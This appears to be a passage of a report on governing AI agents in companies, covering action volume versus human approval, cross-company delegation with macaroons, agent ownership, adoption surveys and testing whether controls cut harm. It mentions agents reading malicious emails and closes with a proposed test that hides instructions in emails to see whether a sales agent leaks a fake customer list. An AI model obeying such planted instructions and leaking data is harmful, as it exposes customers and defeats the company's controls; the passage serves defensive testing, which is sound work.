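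### More actions than people can follow

Forty agents that each act every two seconds take 72,000 actions an hour. If each action needed a 30-second human approval, a company would need 600 reviewers, even without approval fatigue. Fisher and Galluzzo acknowledge that agents can far surpass people in speed and scale.

Existing automatic controls handle the speed of agents fairly well. At ten microseconds per decision, 72,000 decisions take less than a second of computing time. The company can also limit how many actions its agents take per hour, individually and in total. But if a control's rule is wrong, the control now applies that wrong rule 72,000 times an hour.

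Recording an agent's action also takes longer than deciding whether to allow it. *Five Primitives* warns that requests will queue if the system has to sign each entry in a chained log before it lets the agent act. The system could save the entry first and sign it a little later, but then the agent acts before its record is protected against tampering, so the paper rightly treats this as a decision about security as well as speed.

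Large numbers of agents cause a different problem for registration. According to *Five Primitives*, people who must register agents beforehand will either skip the step or run their agents elsewhere to avoid the delay. The paper proposes searching for agents in several places and investigating where the results differ. A running program that holds a valid credential but appears in nobody's code is a serious concern, while an agent that appears in code but never runs is a minor one. Aurite AI, which wrote the paper, has built this search as a software library, but its running product doesn't use it yet.

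New controls require extra work, which a company should weigh against the risk. Aurite AI's design needs an extra program beside every agent to obtain the agent's credentials, and Aurite AI calls this the largest obstacle to adoption. A governed agent also takes several times as much code as an ungoverned one, although later agents can reuse most of it. Aurite AI concedes in its paper that checks inside the agent's own program are enough if the agent has a small, fixed set of actions, stays within one organisation and never has to prove its conduct to an outsider. For example, an agent that only reorders printer paper might meet these conditions.

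Added controls can also fail unnoticed. Aurite AI's log-verification component verified nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. A weekly test with a deliberately altered log entry would have revealed the fault.

### Chains that cross organisations

The company lets Brightwell's sales agent read an order and book a delivery at the company's warehouse in November. Brightwell's agent passes part of the job to a haulier's agent, which needs only to book a delivery on 12 November. Tallam applies the overlap rule to the whole chain, so the last agent has only the unexpired rights that every link allows. The haulier's agent can therefore book a delivery on 12 November, but it can't read the order or book a delivery on the 13th.

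Token exchange can produce the same result if Brightwell's agent asks the company's authorisation server for a narrower token. Tallam's design extends an alternative called a macaroon, a credential whose holder can add restrictions but can't remove earlier ones. Brightwell could add "12 November only" without contacting the company, and the warehouse would check all the restrictions when the haulier's agent presented the credential.

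This works well when the warehouse belongs to the company that issued the first right, but less well when the companies describe rights differently. *Five Primitives* argues that each customer must define its own list of actions, because no vendor can foresee what an agent's tools will do. At the haulier, "book a delivery" might include accepting a charge for late unloading. Two companies can't work out where their permissions overlap until they agree on what each action includes.

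The greater difficulty is that Tallam relies on one decision point with access to the agent's plan, its chain of delegation and the history of its session. No company has that information about another company's agents. The warehouse can verify the haulier's credential, but it can't check whether the haulier's agent has just read a malicious email. The data-flow rule also stops applying once data reaches another company. If Brightwell properly receives ten customers' addresses for deliveries, Brightwell's controls determine whether its agent can forward them.

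The company can revoke Brightwell's access, but this doesn't retrieve the addresses. A commenter from the software company Atsign, replying to NIST's post, says Atsign's product can extend revocation to data already delivered. The commenter gives no evidence, and the method would presumably depend on the recipient's software. Without such a method, the company has to rely on its contract with Brightwell.

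Neither existing identity standards nor the new proposals solve this problem. For now, a company can limit its exposure by giving outside agents single-use rights that expire within hours and sending them only the data the job requires.

### Who answers for an agent?

An employee who splits orders to avoid the EUR 5,000 limit risks a warning or dismissal, and colleagues who hear about it may become more careful. The company can't deter an agent, because an agent has no job to lose. It can rewrite the agent's prompt and test it again, but it has to rely more on technical limits than it does with employees. Someone also has to be accountable for what the agent does.

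The agent registry already names an owner for each agent. *The Integrator Advantage* adds a one-page charter that also states the agent's users and data sources, what it must not do, how to measure its success and how to shut it down.

Naming an owner in an agent's charter achieves little if the owner can't influence the agent. Disciplining the head of procurement for an order she couldn't have stopped won't make the next one safer. She needs the authority to suspend the agent, reduce its permissions and reject a new version. She also needs time to review it. If she owns 60 agents and spends half an hour on each one every quarter, the reviews take 30 hours a quarter.

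*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), a Cloud Security Alliance survey report, suggests that companies assign responsibility for agents in many different ways. When an agent does something unintended, 28% of respondents hold the security or IT team responsible, 25% the developers and 18% the business or product owner. Another 9% share responsibility between teams, 6% assign it to the user who started the agent, and 15% are unsure. Each company can have its own clear rule, so this variation isn't necessarily a problem, but where respondents are unsure, the company probably doesn't have a rule that its staff know.

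There is some evidence that organisations with clear ownership of AI tend to have better controls. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* reports an average maturity score of 2.6 on a four-level scale for organisations with clear ownership of responsible AI, and 1.8 for those without it. Careful organisations may simply be more likely both to name an owner and to have good controls. The scale also includes governance, so naming an owner may itself raise the score. The survey asked about responsibility for AI in general, not whether each agent had an owner.

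### How far organisations have got

Survey findings about agents and their controls often lose important details when other writers repeat them. The 68% figure that *The Integrator Advantage* cites comes from Baron, and the 91% and 10% figures come from Okta's *AI at Work 2025* (2025). *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) provides McKinsey's latest figures on the use of agents.

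| Figure | Who paid | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 22% | McKinsey | 1,719 people, May to June 2026 | their organisation is scaling agents in at least one function (40% where annual revenue is at least USD 1 billion, 22% at smaller organisations) |
| 68% | Aembit, which sells identity software for agents | 228 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | they can't "very clearly" distinguish agents' actions from people's |
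| 91% | Okta | 260 executives, April to May 2025 | their organisation uses AI agents |
| 10% | Okta | the same 260 executives | their organisation has a well-developed strategy or roadmap for managing non-human identities |

Only 32% of Baron's respondents chose the strongest answer, so the 68% includes everyone else, possibly including many who can usually tell an AI agent from a human. The press release, the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), omits the word "very" from the 68% finding. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to whatever or whoever started them, though only 25% agreed strongly. Aembit also helped write the questionnaire.

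Okta's 10% figure covers all non-human identities, including devices and ordinary service accounts, and Okta doesn't publish the exact question. Li reports it as the share of organisations with "governance in place", which is a different claim, because an organisation can have permissions, logs and owners for its agents without a well-developed strategy for all non-human identities.

Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* surveyed 292 executives and 492 office workers in March 2026. It found that 92% of the executives' organisations used agents, but the question gave Microsoft Copilot and GitHub Copilot as examples, and many people use these as assistants rather than agents. Okta sees significant progress in the 53% with an established strategy for deploying AI, but this figure isn't comparable with the earlier 10% because the two survey questions covered different things.

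Tinkoff and colleagues defined agents more strictly, as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. By that definition, 27% of respondents from large organisations and 41% from smaller ones reported no use of agents. Even in IT, where scaling was most common, only 12% of all respondents said their organisation was scaling agents. Many companies therefore still have time to set up controls before agents spread widely.

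Few organisations seem to have finished extending their controls to agents. In Baron's survey, which allowed multiple answers, only 36% gave agents their own identities, while 43% used shared service accounts and 31% let agents act under a person's identity. For sensitive actions, 53% required human approval and 32% used automatic checks while the agent ran. In Okta's 2026 survey, 34% of executives said their organisation always applied the same security controls to agents and other automated systems as to employees. Deloitte found that 21% of 3,235 business and IT leaders reported a mature governance model for agents, and about a third of the organisations in McKinsey's survey on trust reached level three or higher for agent controls.

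The surveys all found that many companies haven't applied the controls they already have, although sponsors that sell identity products benefit from alarming numbers, and words such as "mature" mean different things to different people. This finding supports Fisher and Galluzzo's advice to start with the basics. It doesn't settle whether extending existing controls is enough, because a company can't learn that until it has tried.

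### Do the controls reduce harm?

None of these surveys measures whether a control reduces harm. They cover organisations' practices and confidence, but don't compare losses with and without a particular control. Tallam and *Five Primitives* don't measure this either, and *Five Primitives* states that it isn't an evaluation.

Even the rate of incidents is uncertain. In Okta's 2026 survey, 58% of executives reported an AI-related security problem or close call in the past year. In McKinsey's survey on trust, about 8% of organisations reported AI-related incidents. Okta's figure includes close calls, which are much easier to report than incidents, and the surveys reached different people, so the two figures can't show a change over time.

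A proper trial would assign similar agents at random to work with or without a new control, then count serious incidents and completed tasks. If 1% of agents cause a serious incident in a month and the control halves that, researchers would need about 4,700 agents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few companies have that many, so several would have to pool their results and agree on what counts as a serious incident.

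A single company can run a smaller test of the data-flow rule. It could create a fake customer list and an outside mailbox, give the sales agent the same 300 tasks with and without the rule, and hide instructions in some of the emails. It should count how many names leaked and how many messages about delivery vans failed to reach Brightwell.
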